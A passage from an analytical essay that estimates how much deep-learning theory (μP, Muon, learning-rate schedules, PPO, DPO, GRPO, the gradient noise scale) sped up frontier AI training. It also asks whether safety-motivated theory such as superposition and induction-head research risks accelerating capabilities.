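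In the most careful comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the best alternatives to AdamW gave a small speed-up. They tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time and kept any change that helped, until no further change did. For the largest, they extrapolated the best settings with a fitted formula. They defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer needs. The table shows approximate values for the best matrix-based methods, which include Muon and SOAP, a combination of Shampoo and Adam.

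| Parameters | Speed-up over tuned AdamW | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 | 29% |
| 300 to 520 million | 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.2 billion | 1.1 | 9% |

Models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained at eight times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, averaged 67.0 on ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.2 with AdamW. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio.

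Larger experiments in 2026 make that prediction look too pessimistic. Khona and colleagues, at Nvidia, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 3 trillion tokens, once with Muon and once with AdamW. With the same batch size, the Muon model had a lower training loss and scored 58.2 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 54.5 for the AdamW model. Their coding averages were the same. When they trained a 72-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 4.5 points higher on coding but 3.3 points lower on mathematics. That comparison is less controlled, because the Muon run used twice the batch size and raised it gradually from a small value. Khona and colleagues also matched the learning rates by a rule instead of tuning them separately for each optimizer, and the benchmark differences don't translate into a compute-equivalent gain.

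*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) estimates that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. The fitted loss curves for the two optimizers have nearly the same slope, so Muon's gain would stay about the same as compute grew. Published estimates differ on both the size of the gain and its trend, with Moonshot's near 2 and Wen and colleagues' falling to 1.1. A gain between 1.1 and 1.6 seems more likely than a doubling, but nobody has published a comparison in which both optimizers were thoroughly tuned at frontier scale.

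### Why weak baselines inflate the gain

Many inventors of optimizers have claimed to halve the compute needed for training. Several of them used a recipe from GPT-3, with AdamW as the optimizer, as their baseline. Wen and colleagues got nearly the same improvement on a model with about 100 million parameters by keeping AdamW and raising only the recipe's peak learning rate.

Loss falls so slowly with added compute that a slightly mistuned baseline can make a new optimizer appear to save a lot of compute. In the experiments that gave Muon a 1.55-fold gain, loss fell roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute. If poor settings raise the baseline's loss by 1 per cent, the baseline needs 1.01^(1/0.05), or about 1.22, times as much compute to reach the loss it would have had with good settings. The 1.55-fold gain corresponds to a loss only 2.2 per cent lower.

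Optimizers need to be tuned separately for a fair comparison, because each has its own best settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer. It also matters when the loss is measured, because loss curves can cross while the learning rate falls, and the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through a run may not have it at the end.

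The same problem affects improvements to Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a new weight-decay rule for Muon and found that about 90 per cent of the reported gain in small models disappeared once ordinary Muon was tuned just as carefully. The share that remained grew with model size, from about 10 to 21 per cent, so a skeptic who tested only small models would have dismissed a real effect. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a variant of Muon was 1.58 or 0.70 times as efficient as the original, depending on the rule for carrying its learning rate from small models to large ones.

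Comparisons by tokens also leave out the time each step takes. For a square layer of width n, one round of Muon's approximation takes about 6n³ operations, so five rounds take about 30n³. Training the layer on a batch of B tokens takes about 6n²B, so Muon adds a fraction 5n/B to the work. That is less than 0.1 per cent for a width of 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens, but 47 per cent for a width of 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens.

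Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW at small scale on a single chip. On language models, Muon did better when both optimizers saw the same amount of data, but AdamW did better when both had the same amount of time. Updating the weights took 56 to 63 per cent of Muon's training time and about 9 per cent of AdamW's. Large runs have a different problem, because chips must exchange data to assemble the whole matrices that Muon needs. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters learned more per step with Muon, but reached intermediate losses in less time with AdamW. Khona and colleagues have published software that can reduce this delay.

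### Lowering the learning rate

Developers usually end a run with a much lower learning rate than they used for most of it. On the simple loss |x|, a method with steps of size η can't settle closer to the minimum than about η, but tiny steps take too long to get there. Large steps followed by small ones solve both problems. Convex optimization makes this precise. Dividing the regret bound by the number of steps T, and assuming that no gradient is larger than G, gives a bound on the average loss above the minimum:

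excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The best constant learning rate is D/(G√T), which gives an error bound of DG/√T. This bound applies to the average of all the parameter values visited during the run, but developers use the final values. With a constant rate, the bound for the final values is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. In 2023 Aaron Defazio and colleagues proved that lowering the rate linearly to zero removes this factor, and found that this schedule matched or outperformed the popular cosine schedule on a range of practical problems.

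Google had already used straight-line decay for BERT in 2018, so here theory justified an existing practice. It also gave a reason to decay the learning rate to zero, when many developers stopped at a tenth of the peak. In 2025, Shane Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras found that a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 with decay to a tenth, despite using 60 per cent fewer tokens. The gain is smaller in shorter runs. DeepSeek's recent models still end at a tenth of their peak rates.

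Fabian Schaipp and colleagues reported a closer match between theory and practice in 2025. They plotted a bound for convex problems under different learning-rate schedules, and the curves looked much like the losses of real language models, including the sudden drop when a developer starts to lower a constant rate. They then used the bound to choose a new learning rate for extending a finished run, which improved models with 124 million and 210 million parameters. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and nobody has fully explained why the bound works so well.

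The most important recent change in learning-rate schedules had a practical motive. As Zhou and colleagues explain, a cosine schedule requires developers to fix the length of the run in advance. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, developers can decide during the run when to stop, and several large projects have adopted this schedule. Researchers later used convex theory to explain why it performs well.

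### Choosing the batch size

Larger batches of examples give a more accurate gradient and let a developer use more chips at once, but beyond some size the extra examples add little. In 2018 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI derived a way to predict that size. If the loss is approximately quadratic near the current parameters and each step uses the best learning rate, the progress from a batch of B examples is

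progress = (maximum progress)/(1 + 𝓑/B)

where 𝓑 is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient between examples, added up over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. If 𝓑 is 1,000, a batch of 1,000 examples makes half the maximum progress, a batch of 4,000 makes 80 per cent, and larger batches mostly waste computation.

The simple form assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is false for real networks. Its predictions of the useful batch size were still right to within about a factor of ten on tasks from recognizing digits to playing the video game Dota 2, and the useful batch size varied by far more than that across these tasks. A developer can measure 𝓑 during a single run instead of trying many batch sizes.

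This advice changed practice at the frontier. According to its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI measured the noise scale during training and used it to guide the choice of batch size, which was 3.2 million tokens for the largest model. The derivation came before that use and is theory in the narrow sense, although OpenAI also relied on measurements. The benefit is mostly shorter training time, which compute-equivalent gain barely captures.

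Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI argued in 2025 that the noise scale rests on assumptions too strong for it to be trusted for language models. They instead measured the largest batch size that doesn't harm training, by branching off short runs with different batch sizes. They found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By increasing the batch size during training, they matched an earlier 1-billion-parameter model with 43 per cent fewer steps. Their measurements took the place of the original theory's formula, but they kept its main practical lesson, which was to increase the batch size as training proceeds.

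### From a guarantee to PPO

After pretraining, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives rewards and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that were rewarded. The model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible action, such as writing a particular token. The advantage A of an action is how much more reward it earns than the policy earns on average in the same situation.

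Large updates are risky because the advantages were measured under the old policy. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues, extending a result from 2002, proved a bound on this risk:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + estimated gain − C·K, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

J is the expected total reward, and ε is the size of the largest advantage. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and K is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. If each update makes the right-hand side higher than J(old), performance never falls.

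The bound is too conservative to use. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600ε, and the bound can guarantee an improvement only if K is below about 0.000013. Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty and maximized the estimated gain while keeping the average divergence below a fixed limit, typically 0.01. Their method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), still limits each update, but the proof no longer applies to it.

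Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, went further. It replaces the limit on divergence with a simple rule for each action. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" keeps r between the two numbers. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, the model gains nothing from raising it above 0.6. This takes little extra computation and works with ordinary optimizers. OpenAI used PPO to train ChatGPT, so a descendant of the bound reached one of the most widely used AI products.

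In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO in their tests came from details of the code, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate. They also found that clipping alone didn't keep the new policy close to the old one. Researchers had used theory to identify a real danger and propose a remedy, but much of the improvement came from ordinary engineering.

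### A closed-form shortcut for preferences

ChatGPT's developers trained a separate reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then used PPO to raise the reward it predicted for ChatGPT's answers. A penalty kept ChatGPT close to its starting point. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford used a few lines of algebra to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO.

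The goal is to maximize the average reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Researchers already knew the exact solution:

p(y) = p₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y to a given question, p(y) is the new one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 0.5 and one answer earns 1 more than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Solving for the reward gives

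R(y) = β·ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β·ln Z

In a standard model of choice, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b depends only on R(a) − R(b). Subtracting the rewards cancels Z, which is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over all possible answers. This leaves only probabilities that the two models can calculate, so a developer can train the new model directly on the recorded choices, much as in pretraining.

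DPO is among the clearest cases of a derivation changing practice, because the formula is hard to guess and developers adopted it within months. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta wrote that DPO took less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta modified the formula after finding that it sometimes made training unstable. The derivation guarantees the same result as optimizing the original goal only if the choice model is right and the data covers enough answers. Other researchers found in 2024 that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO, most clearly on difficult programming problems.

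### What survives in reasoning models

DPO learns from recorded choices, whereas developers of reasoning models mostly want a model to try problems and learn from whether its answers are correct. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its R1 reasoning model. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the average reward in each situation. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and computes the advantage of each one as

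A = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

Very little of the 2015 guarantee applies to training language models. Developers usually set γ to 1, which makes C infinite. In its first experiments with GRPO, DeepSeek updated the model only once after each round of answers, so r was exactly 1 in every gradient calculation and the clipping had no effect. ByteDance researchers later dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model and allowed larger increases than decreases in probability, because experiments showed that this kept the model exploring.

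GRPO uses an older piece of theory almost unchanged. In 1992 Ronald Williams proved that the gradient of the expected reward is the average of (reward − b) times the gradient of the logarithm of the answer's probability. The baseline b can be any number that doesn't depend on the answer, since subtracting it can reduce noise without changing the average. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as b. It also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has no such justification. In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues showed that this division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, and they recommended removing it.

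Theory also prompted at least one later correction. PPO and GRPO compute r separately for each token, while the reward applies to the whole answer. Alibaba's Qwen team argued in 2025 that this misuses importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. Their alternative computes r from the probability of the complete answer, adjusted for its length. They reported that it stabilized the training of large mixture-of-experts models, and they used it for Qwen3. This evidence comes from the method's developer. Companies with closed reasoning models rarely disclose which of these methods they use.

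## How much earlier did theory bring these gains?

A more efficient training method brings a capability forward by as long as developers would otherwise have needed to make up the difference. That time depends on how fast effective compute grows, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. According to Bengio and colleagues, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 15-fold a year, and a compute-equivalent gain g is worth

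time = ln g / ln 15 years

The table also shows the result if only compute or only algorithms had kept improving.

| Gain | Both (15-fold a year) | Compute alone (5-fold) | Algorithms alone (3-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 days | 22 days | 32 days |
| 2 | 93 days | 157 days | 230 days |
| 3.7 | 176 days | 297 days | 435 days |

The 15-fold rate is the best guide to when a capability arrives, because a developer who lacks one method can compensate with larger runs and other new methods. It slightly understates how much earlier theory brought these gains, since the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms already includes some of them. Counting compute alone overstates it by more.

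Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer gave a 7.2-fold gain over other architectures, which they equated with nearly two years of progress in algorithms alone. At the 15-fold rate, the same gain equals about nine months of progress. Researchers might have needed two years to find equal savings elsewhere, but with growing budgets, frontier models would have reached the same performance much sooner.

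How fast algorithms improve is uncertain, but compute grows so fast that this matters less than one might expect. Bengio and colleagues give a range of twofold to sixfold a year, which makes a doubling of efficiency worth 110 days at the low end and 74 at the high end. The lowest of the four estimates Tadepalli pools is only about 1.09-fold a year, because it excludes gains that depend on scale, and at that rate a doubling is worth 149 days.

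Assuming a steady rate of progress is also a simplification. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare architecture changes, so a developer without a particular method might find no substitute for it one year and a much better method the next. Ho and colleagues warn that their approach can't reliably measure progress over short periods or the value of specific innovations.

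The conversion can fail altogether for methods that help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100, doubling it changes nothing when T is 50 but doubles capability when T is 400. Similarly, a result about very wide networks could bring no gain when theorists publish it but several months of progress a few years later.

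Efficiency factors also don't count advances that make a task possible, such as the rules for setting starting weights. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image classification but argues that this may strongly understate progress for that reason.

### When the lead ends

A lead from theory lasts only until someone would have found the same method without it. Suppose theorists publish a result in January 2022 that halves the compute needed for training, and developers adopt it at once. Without the theory, engineers would have found the method by experiment in January 2024. Between those dates, developers have twice the effective compute they would otherwise have had, which puts them 93 days ahead. A model that would have appeared on 1 January 2023 appears around 30 September 2022 instead. The lead ends in January 2024, when engineers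 would have made the same gain without the theory, so a model due in 2025 arrives at the same time either way.

Avoiding a two-year delay in discovery therefore brings capabilities forward by only three months. A capability can arrive earlier by at most the length of the delay or ln g / ln 15 years, whichever is shorter. Once the delay exceeds ln g / ln 15 years, a longer delay increases the number of models that arrive early but not how early any of them arrives.

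This assumes the head start has no lasting effects. In practice, a model built sooner starts earning money sooner and can help with research. In Tadepalli's model, a head start is worth a fixed amount of research effort, which takes less time to make up as research grows. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If research grows at that rate and no effort is wasted, then after a year a 30-day head start shrinks to 13 days. If AI systems did most of the research, a better model would also speed up work on its successor, and the head start could last much longer.

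### Would someone else have found it?

Chan argues against crediting theory for μP because researchers could have derived it from a simple toy model or found it by experiment. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), which Greg Yang co-wrote, supports the claim about a toy model. It starts with a deep network without activation functions, trained for one step on one example, then adds more steps, activation functions and more examples. It recovers μP with far less mathematics than Yang's original framework. But it appeared three years after the original derivation, when the answer was already known. The simpler derivation is also theory, so Chan's point shows that nobody needed the elaborate version, but engineers may still have needed some theory.

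The experimental route is better evidence, because engineers had already gone part of the way. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model, with a width of 768, and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest, with a width of 12,288. The rate fell tenfold as the width rose 16-fold, while μP's rule for hidden layers would lower it 16-fold. Depth and batch size also changed, so the rough agreement may be partly luck. The paper lists only one rate per model, so it gives no sign that OpenAI had found the benefit of a separate rate for the embeddings.

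Developers who fit a formula can end up with something close to μP. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that one can always rewrite a fitted rule so that the setting stays roughly constant across model sizes. For example, if the best learning rate falls as N^(−0.22), a developer can tune the rate multiplied by N^0.22 on a small model and reuse that product on a large one. The derived and fitted rules then differ mainly in how well they extrapolate and how much compute the fitting takes. DeepSeek published its fitted formula about two years after "Tensor Programs V" appeared. It therefore seems plausible that these gains would have come one to two years later without μP, though DeepSeek's researchers could have drawn on μP's example.

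Muon's history suggests a longer delay. The spectral idea behind it was almost unused from 2015 to 2024, and nobody is known to have reached the same update by trial and error in that time, although every developer would have benefited from a better optimizer. In 2023 Google researchers had a computer search through possible update rules, and it found a different one, Lion, which uses only the sign of each entry. But early theory doesn't guarantee an early gain. The 2015 paper did little, if anything, to speed up the training of large models until someone made its method practical.

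Even an easy discovery can take a long time. Tadepalli lists the corrected balance between model size and data among the easy gains that AI research has already used up. Yet the faulty 2020 scaling law went uncorrected for 26 months, though some laboratories may have known about the error without disclosing it.

Duplicated work and demand for new methods both make rediscovery more likely in AI research. Economic models of research, including Tadepalli's, often assume that teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. This is wasteful, but it means the field loses little time if one team is missing. Duplication protected diffusion from such a delay, because Song and Ermon reached a similar method by a different route, but few people were working on spectral descent. As for demand, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods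 suited to large scale because budgets were growing. If so, they would probably have looked for a missing method once it became useful.

### Where to look and what to trust

Defenders of theory can reply that rediscovery looks easy only in hindsight, because a derivation shows researchers where to look. μP is their best example. According to Simon and colleagues, the analysis showed that under every way of scaling the settings with width that neither explodes nor becomes trivial, the features either stay frozen, as in the neural tangent kernel, or change during training, as in μP.

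By a rough count, the theory could save an engineer from testing 729 combinations of scaling rules at several widths. That assumes three candidate rules (constant, 1/√n and 1/n) for the starting weights and for the learning rate, in each of the embedding, hidden and output layers, which gives 3⁶ combinations. But engineers rarely test them all. Changing one setting at a time takes only 12 trials, and one of those would be raising the embedding learning rate, the change that matters most. The derivation didn't single out that change. The theory's main contribution may have been the idea that different layers need different rules, which gave people a reason to run such trials.

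The other argument for theory is that it gives developers confidence in a training run they can't afford to repeat. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a current frontier run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If a derivation cut the chance of losing a $500 million run from 10 to 5 per cent, it would save $25 million on average.

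In the best-documented cases, however, developers got their confidence mostly from measurement. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve to smaller runs. Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws inform major investment decisions, but stress that these laws are observed regularities and may break down at larger scales. μP isn't certain to work either, because real training violates its assumptions. Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer also depends on gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, which μP's derivation ignores. A careful engineer would still test μP on a series of increasingly large models before relying on it.

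DeepSeek's constraint on hyper-connections is a better example of theory giving confidence. It guarantees a bound at every depth, which no number of test runs could establish. However, leaving out the mixing would give the same assurance.

### The main cases compared

In the table, (J) marks a judgement rather than a measurement or a documented fact. The figures in days use the 15-fold rate, which is only a rough guide for the older cases.

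| Case | Theory first? | Frontier use | Gain in training compute | Likely delay without theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for starting weights | Yes | Confirmed | Not measurable | Under a year (J) |
| Adam | Partly (J) | Confirmed | 1.67 in a small model (69 days) | Under a year (J) |
| Gradient noise scale | Yes | Confirmed at OpenAI | Mainly shortens runs | Under a year (J) |
| μP | Yes | Inferred (J) | 1 to 1.8 (0 to 79 days) (J) | 1 to 2 years (J) |
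| Chinchilla's allocation | No, a fitted law | Confirmed at DeepMind | 2 to 3.7 (93 to 176 days) | None without derivations (J); 1 to 2 years without fitted laws (J) |
| Diffusion | Yes | Confirmed for images and video | No estimate | 2 to 4 years (J) |
| State-space layers | Yes | Confirmed at Nvidia | Mainly speeds up finished models | 1 to 2 years (J) |
| Constrained hyper-connections | Yes | Confirmed at DeepSeek | About 1, compared with no mixing (J) | Months (J) |
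| DPO | Yes | Confirmed at Meta | No estimate | 1 to 2 years (J) |
| Muon | Yes | Confirmed at Moonshot and DeepSeek | 1.1 to 1.6 (13 to 63 days) (J) | 2 to 5 years (J) |

The estimated delays are shortest where engineers had another method readily available, such as batch normalization instead of carefully chosen starting weights, Hinton's heuristic instead of Adam, or simple trials to choose the batch size. The estimate for state-space layers is also shorter because of research on simplified attention.

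Diffusion and Muon have the longest estimates because nobody is known to have reached either by experiment alone. The estimate for DPO is based on how hard its formula is to guess, but developers already had PPO, so a delay would have meant extra computation and effort rather than the loss of a capability. Chinchilla's allocation has the best-supported gain because Ho and colleagues separately calculated a 2-fold to 4-fold saving in compute for frontier models, depending on their size.

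The leads can't simply be added together, because many fall in different years. By these estimates, μP's lead ran from 2022 to about 2024 and Muon's began in late 2024, so language models probably never had the full benefit of both at once. If we count only derivations with an estimated gain, theory put frontier language models at most about 11 weeks ahead at any time since 2022, and probably less (J). The broad definition also includes Chinchilla, whose gain overlaps with μP's. With the lower estimate of 2 for Chinchilla, the combined lead is between three and six months (J), although part of it only made up for the mistake in the 2020 law.

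### What the table leaves out

Companies may have derived useful rules and kept them secret, and outsiders can't estimate the value of any such rules. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. This suggests that the companies learn mainly from experiments, though their researchers may use unpublished theory to choose which experiments to run.

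Theory can also save compute by ruling out bad ideas, but nobody records the runs that researchers decide not to make. For example, the analysis of infinitely wide networks showed that one natural way of scaling them stops their features from changing during training. If results like this spared a developer ten failed trials, each using 1 per cent of the main run's compute, the saving would be equivalent to a gain of about 1.1-fold, or 13 days of progress.

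Some of theory's influence came through people. Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist before he helped fit the 2020 scaling laws. Jeremy Bernstein co-wrote "A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning" with Yang a year before he helped develop Muon, and both works rely on the spectral norm. Such researchers brought habits from theory to practical problems; for example, they expected simple laws to describe complicated systems. Many of them had trained in physics or mathematics first, so it is hard to say how much of this to credit to deep learning theory.

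Theory also took up time that theorists could have spent on other work. Tadepalli estimates, mainly from the cost of running models, that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If theorists had instead added 5 per cent to that effort by doing ordinary capabilities research, AI would have been about 5.4 per cent more efficient. That is worth seven days of progress, or between 3 and 17 days over Tadepalli's range of uncertainty. On that assumption, theory sped up the frontier only if it brought more than about a week of progress. The actual loss was probably smaller, since many theorists would have stayed in mathematics or physics.

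If LeCun is right that a preference for methods with guarantees held back neural networks for years, that delay would outweigh all the measured leads in the table.

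## How risky is safety-motivated theory, judged by this record?

Some researchers study how neural networks learn because they want to make AI safer. They hope to find out why a trained model behaves as it does, or to predict what the next one will be able to do. Critics worry that developers will use the same understanding to build stronger models sooner.

For a safety-motivated theory project to speed up frontier AI, its result must meet four conditions. It must concern something developers can change, such as a learning rate, a layer design or a choice of data. It must hold for models as large as those at the frontier. Developers must adopt it, and they must get it sooner than they would have found it themselves. If the chances of meeting these conditions are 30, 30, 20 and 50 per cent, multiplying them implies that about 0.9 per cent of projects would speed up the frontier. Those figures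 are guesses, and they should differ a lot between kinds of theory.

### Four kinds of safety-motivated theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it explains the data. Roughly, such a learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

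nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how finely the parameters must be tuned to reach the solution. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 100 higher. With a million examples, the lower loss is worth 1,000 and the extra complexity costs about 1,380, so the learner keeps the simple solution. At about 1.4 million examples it switches. Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, looks for sudden changes of this kind in real networks.

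Developers can estimate λ but have no direct way to set it, so the theory has trouble with the first step. People also disagree about how much it explains. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, one person says that it shows how very large models can avoid generalizing poorly, but that real networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian weighing. Another objects that it shows only that networks strongly favour some solutions, not why those solutions tend to be good. The most likely route to a capabilities gain is probably through data. If researchers could use the theory to trace an ability to particular training examples, developers could choose better examples.

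Toy models of superposition come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When most features are zero most of the time, the network stores more features than it has numbers to hold them. It can fit five features into two numbers by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. If one feature is on, its two neighbours also register at 0.31 of its strength, and the other two register at −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values, and making the bias b slightly negative removes the small positive ones. The scheme fails when several features are on at once, so it works only if that is rare.

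This picture led to sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate the overlapping features. Chan says at least one frontier laboratory uses variants of these tools in production, and he considers the toy models more productive than all of deep learning theory. The toy models have also begun to inform scaling theory. The squared overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and in 2025 Yizhou Liu and colleagues used this to argue that strong superposition makes loss fall in inverse proportion to a model's width. Their argument accounts for a regularity developers already exploit. It gives them no new setting to try, though a larger discovery might. Marius Hobbhahn and Chan suggested in 2023 that a breakthrough in understanding superposition could lead to architectures that need a tenth of the compute. They thought a method for reading out the features carried less risk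 than a fundamental insight into the transformer.

Researchers who study training phases look at when an ability appears and what changes inside the network at that moment. The best-known example is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. If a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head predicts "B". An earlier attention head first marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then finds the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using its context.

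Most such findings describe training without suggesting a change to it. Olsson and colleagues, however, tested their explanation by altering the architecture. They let each attention head blend a token's key, the list of numbers that other tokens search, with the key of the previous token:

k′(t) = s·k(t) + (1 − s)·k(t − 1)

With these "smeared" keys, one-layer networks also developed the ability, and two-layer networks developed it earlier. This was a control experiment, but developers could also copy the design.

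Scaling and hyperparameter theory passes the first step by definition, since it concerns settings developers must choose. It helps most when mistakes are expensive and developers can't afford a second attempt. μP, Chinchilla's allocation and the gradient noise scale are all examples, so new work of this kind most closely resembles past successes. Its use for safety is less clear. Chan says in the same discussion that the main application of theory to safety is probably something other than μP. The case is stronger when the goal is to forecast dangerous abilities, because a reliable forecast gives regulators and developers time to prepare. But developers can also use that forecast to decide whether a larger run is worth the money.

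The fourth step is somewhat reassuring even here. Many people at AI companies work on scaling and learning rates, and they can fit formulas to experiments. Compared with a safety researcher who studies λ, one who enters this field is more likely to find something useful to developers, but also more likely to find something that developers would have had within a few months anyway.

### The case of the hungry hippos

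The most discussed example of safety research feeding into capabilities involves *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022), which investigated why state-space layers did worse than attention at modelling language. It tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the model is given a special token, then other tokens, then the special token again, and must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must output "2". Random guessing scores 5 per cent on the first task and 25 per cent on the second.

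In the table below, S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space designs, and H3 is the new one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The perplexities come from separate models with about 125 million parameters, each trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Design | Induction head (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
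| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

H3 gets its scores from a simple mechanism. Like attention, it computes a query Q, a key K and a value V for each token, and it combines them as

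output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

The shift brings forward the keys of recent tokens. When the model reads "2", the shifted key is the one for "a", so the multiplication stores "2" under "a". The memory keeps it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, its query retrieves "2". An induction head performs the same steps in the same order.

Fu and colleagues openly drew on interpretability research by Olsson's team, which had argued that these abilities account for most of a transformer's capacity to learn from its context. They designed H3 to have the same abilities. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post by the developers of the newest version of Mamba, adds that Anthropic's work on smeared keys inspired the shift.

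#### Was the borrowing necessary?

Other researchers had most of the parts. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had used associative recall as a test in 2016. In an interview in Arize AI's *Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) and Language Modeling with State Space Models*, Tri Dao traced the multiplications to the gates in LSTMs and said people at Google were finding them helpful at the same time. RWKV-4, another recurrent design, mixed neighbouring tokens at about the same date, and Google had already used automated search to find a similar trick for Transformers.

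The perplexities also suggest a limited role. Without attention, H3 closed 88 per cent of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. But adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces improved it more than H3's mechanism had. That hybrid beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the H3 hybrid, even though Gated State Spaces alone had barely outperformed guessing on the induction-head task. The attention layers presumably supplied the missing recall. The large models that use state-space layers are mostly hybrids, so the hybrid results are the more relevant comparison, and there about four-fifths of the measured advantage over the Transformer was available without H3's new layer. The remaining 0.2 points may be partly chance.

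The artificial tasks may have mattered more than the layer. Dan Fu told Arize AI that training a large model and waiting a week to see whether it worked was too expensive for graduate students, while the tasks ran in minutes. When H3 solved them at once, he and his colleagues had the confidence to begin expensive runs. Their laboratory, Hazy Research, then made such tests a habit. *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) describes the weeks it spent refining the recall task, and releases a testbed for others and a comparison of 17 language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Designs based on gated convolutions had trouble recalling earlier words in real text as well as in the artificial task. Theory and interpretability can thus speed up a field by helping engineers find small, quick experiments that predict the results of expensive training runs.

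#### What followed

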